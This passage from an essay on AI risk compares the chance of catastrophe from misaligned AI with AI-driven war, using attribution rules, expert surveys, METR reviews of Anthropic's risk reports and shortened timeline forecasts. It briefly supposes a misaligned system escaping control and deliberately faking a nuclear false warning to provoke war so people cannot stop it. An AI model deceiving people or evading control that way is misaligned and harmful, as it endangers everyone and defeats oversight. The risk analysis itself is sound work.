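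But the worked example counts only nuclear weapons and nuclear winter. Clare's estimate of a 1–2% existential risk from great-power war by 2100 rests almost entirely on weapons that don't exist yet. If AI accounted for a fifth of that risk, its share would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. This is about the same as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, but far below the AI experts' 3%. The comparison at this threshold therefore depends less on how AI affects today's nuclear crises than on whether it helps states invent more destructive weapons.

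Comparing risks by expected deaths, rather than by whether they pass a threshold, gives a different answer. Adding one percentage point to the risk of a war that kills 100 million people adds a million expected deaths. A 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction adds about as many. On this measure, even a small probability of extinction from misaligned AI can outweigh a fairly large increase in the risk of war.

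### Who gets the overlapping cases

Suppose AI leads to a catastrophe in 6% of possible futures. The cause is misalignment alone in 3%, war alone in 1%, and both in the remaining 2%, where a war leads a government to deploy an untested system that escapes control. Misalignment leads war 5% to 1% if the analyst attributes that shared 2% to misalignment, but the two tie at 3% if the analyst attributes it to war.

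| Rule | Misalignment | War |
|---|---|---|
| Assign to the final cause | 5% | 1% |
| Assign to the event that started the chain | 3% | 3% |
| Divide equally | 4% | 2% |

Misalignment is five times as important as war if the 2% of futures involving both are assigned to misalignment, and equally important if they are assigned to war. The definitions used here assign them to direct misalignment, because the AI system acts on goals nobody intended. This avoids double counting but hides much of the benefit of keeping the peace. Preventing the wars would avert a catastrophe in 3% of possible futures, which is half of all the catastrophes, although this rule assigns only 1% to war.

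Conversely, a misaligned system might provoke a nuclear war to keep people too busy to stop it. An investigator who found only a false warning and a frightened leader would record the war as inadvertent, and might never learn that the AI had deliberately caused the false warning.

### Where extra effort would help most

A smaller risk can be the better one to work on if it is easier to reduce. If misalignment carried a 10% risk and a billion dollars could remove 1/200 of it, the money would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If AI added only one percentage point of risk through war, but the same money could remove a tenth of that, the reduction would be 0.1 points, or twice as much.

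Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 extra researchers. After the tournament, the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on prevention, and they gave more to nuclear risk than to AI. They may have favored AI for the extra resources because they thought existing efforts neglected it.

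The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected sensible, cost-effective precautions to help about equally on several routes.

| Risk over five years | Without new precautions | With precautions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% | 10 points |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 points |

These differences are too small to support a ranking. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the precautions, so each expert could imagine a different set, and nobody estimated their cost. Some measures would also reduce more than one of these risks. An agreement that let the United States and China verify each other's AI projects could make each country less tempted to attack the other's projects and give both time to test their systems.

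### How faster AI progress changes the comparison

The direct risk from misaligned AI may be low today. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They wrote the review for METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

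For a forecast covering only the models of mid-2026, this favours the indirect pathways, since a system too weak to take over can still mislead an intelligence officer. But it becomes less reassuring as models improve. The review was also fairly limited. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing.

According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the three main threats in that report are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. War and state breakdown are not among them. This is understandable, because a company can test its own model more easily than it can test how two governments will react to it. As a result, the direct risk gets regular, detailed assessments, while nobody produces an equivalent for the indirect risk from war and state breakdown.

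METR published two further assessments in November 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to three times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

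The estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warn that the model may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

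A short calculation shows how much such forecasts matter. At the nuclear experts' average of 0.24% a year, the risk of nuclear catastrophe over five years is about 1.2%. If AI accounts for a fifth of it, AI adds 0.24 points. Let a be the chance that vastly more capable AI arrives in those five years, and b the chance that it then causes a catastrophe through misalignment within the same period. The direct route carries more risk if:

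a × b > 0.24%

Someone who accepts the new timelines and puts a at 50% needs very little pessimism about alignment to rank misalignment first, because b only has to exceed about 0.5%. Someone who expects slow progress and puts a at 5% needs b to exceed about 5%, which is ten times as high.

Some people are much more pessimistic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Many others remain sceptical of the new timelines. Expecting advanced AI also doesn't have to mean expecting disaster. When the institute asked the tournament's superforecasters to assume that advanced AI arrived by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The question didn't require AI to be the cause, so the 1% could include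 wars.

Faster progress changes the indirect risk too. It leaves less time for job losses and distrust to bring down governments, and for armies to build the sensors and missiles needed for a disarming strike. But it could make preventive war more likely, because power would shift more suddenly. Slower progress would reduce the pressure to start a preventive war but would give AI more time to spread through armies, police forces and political campaigns.
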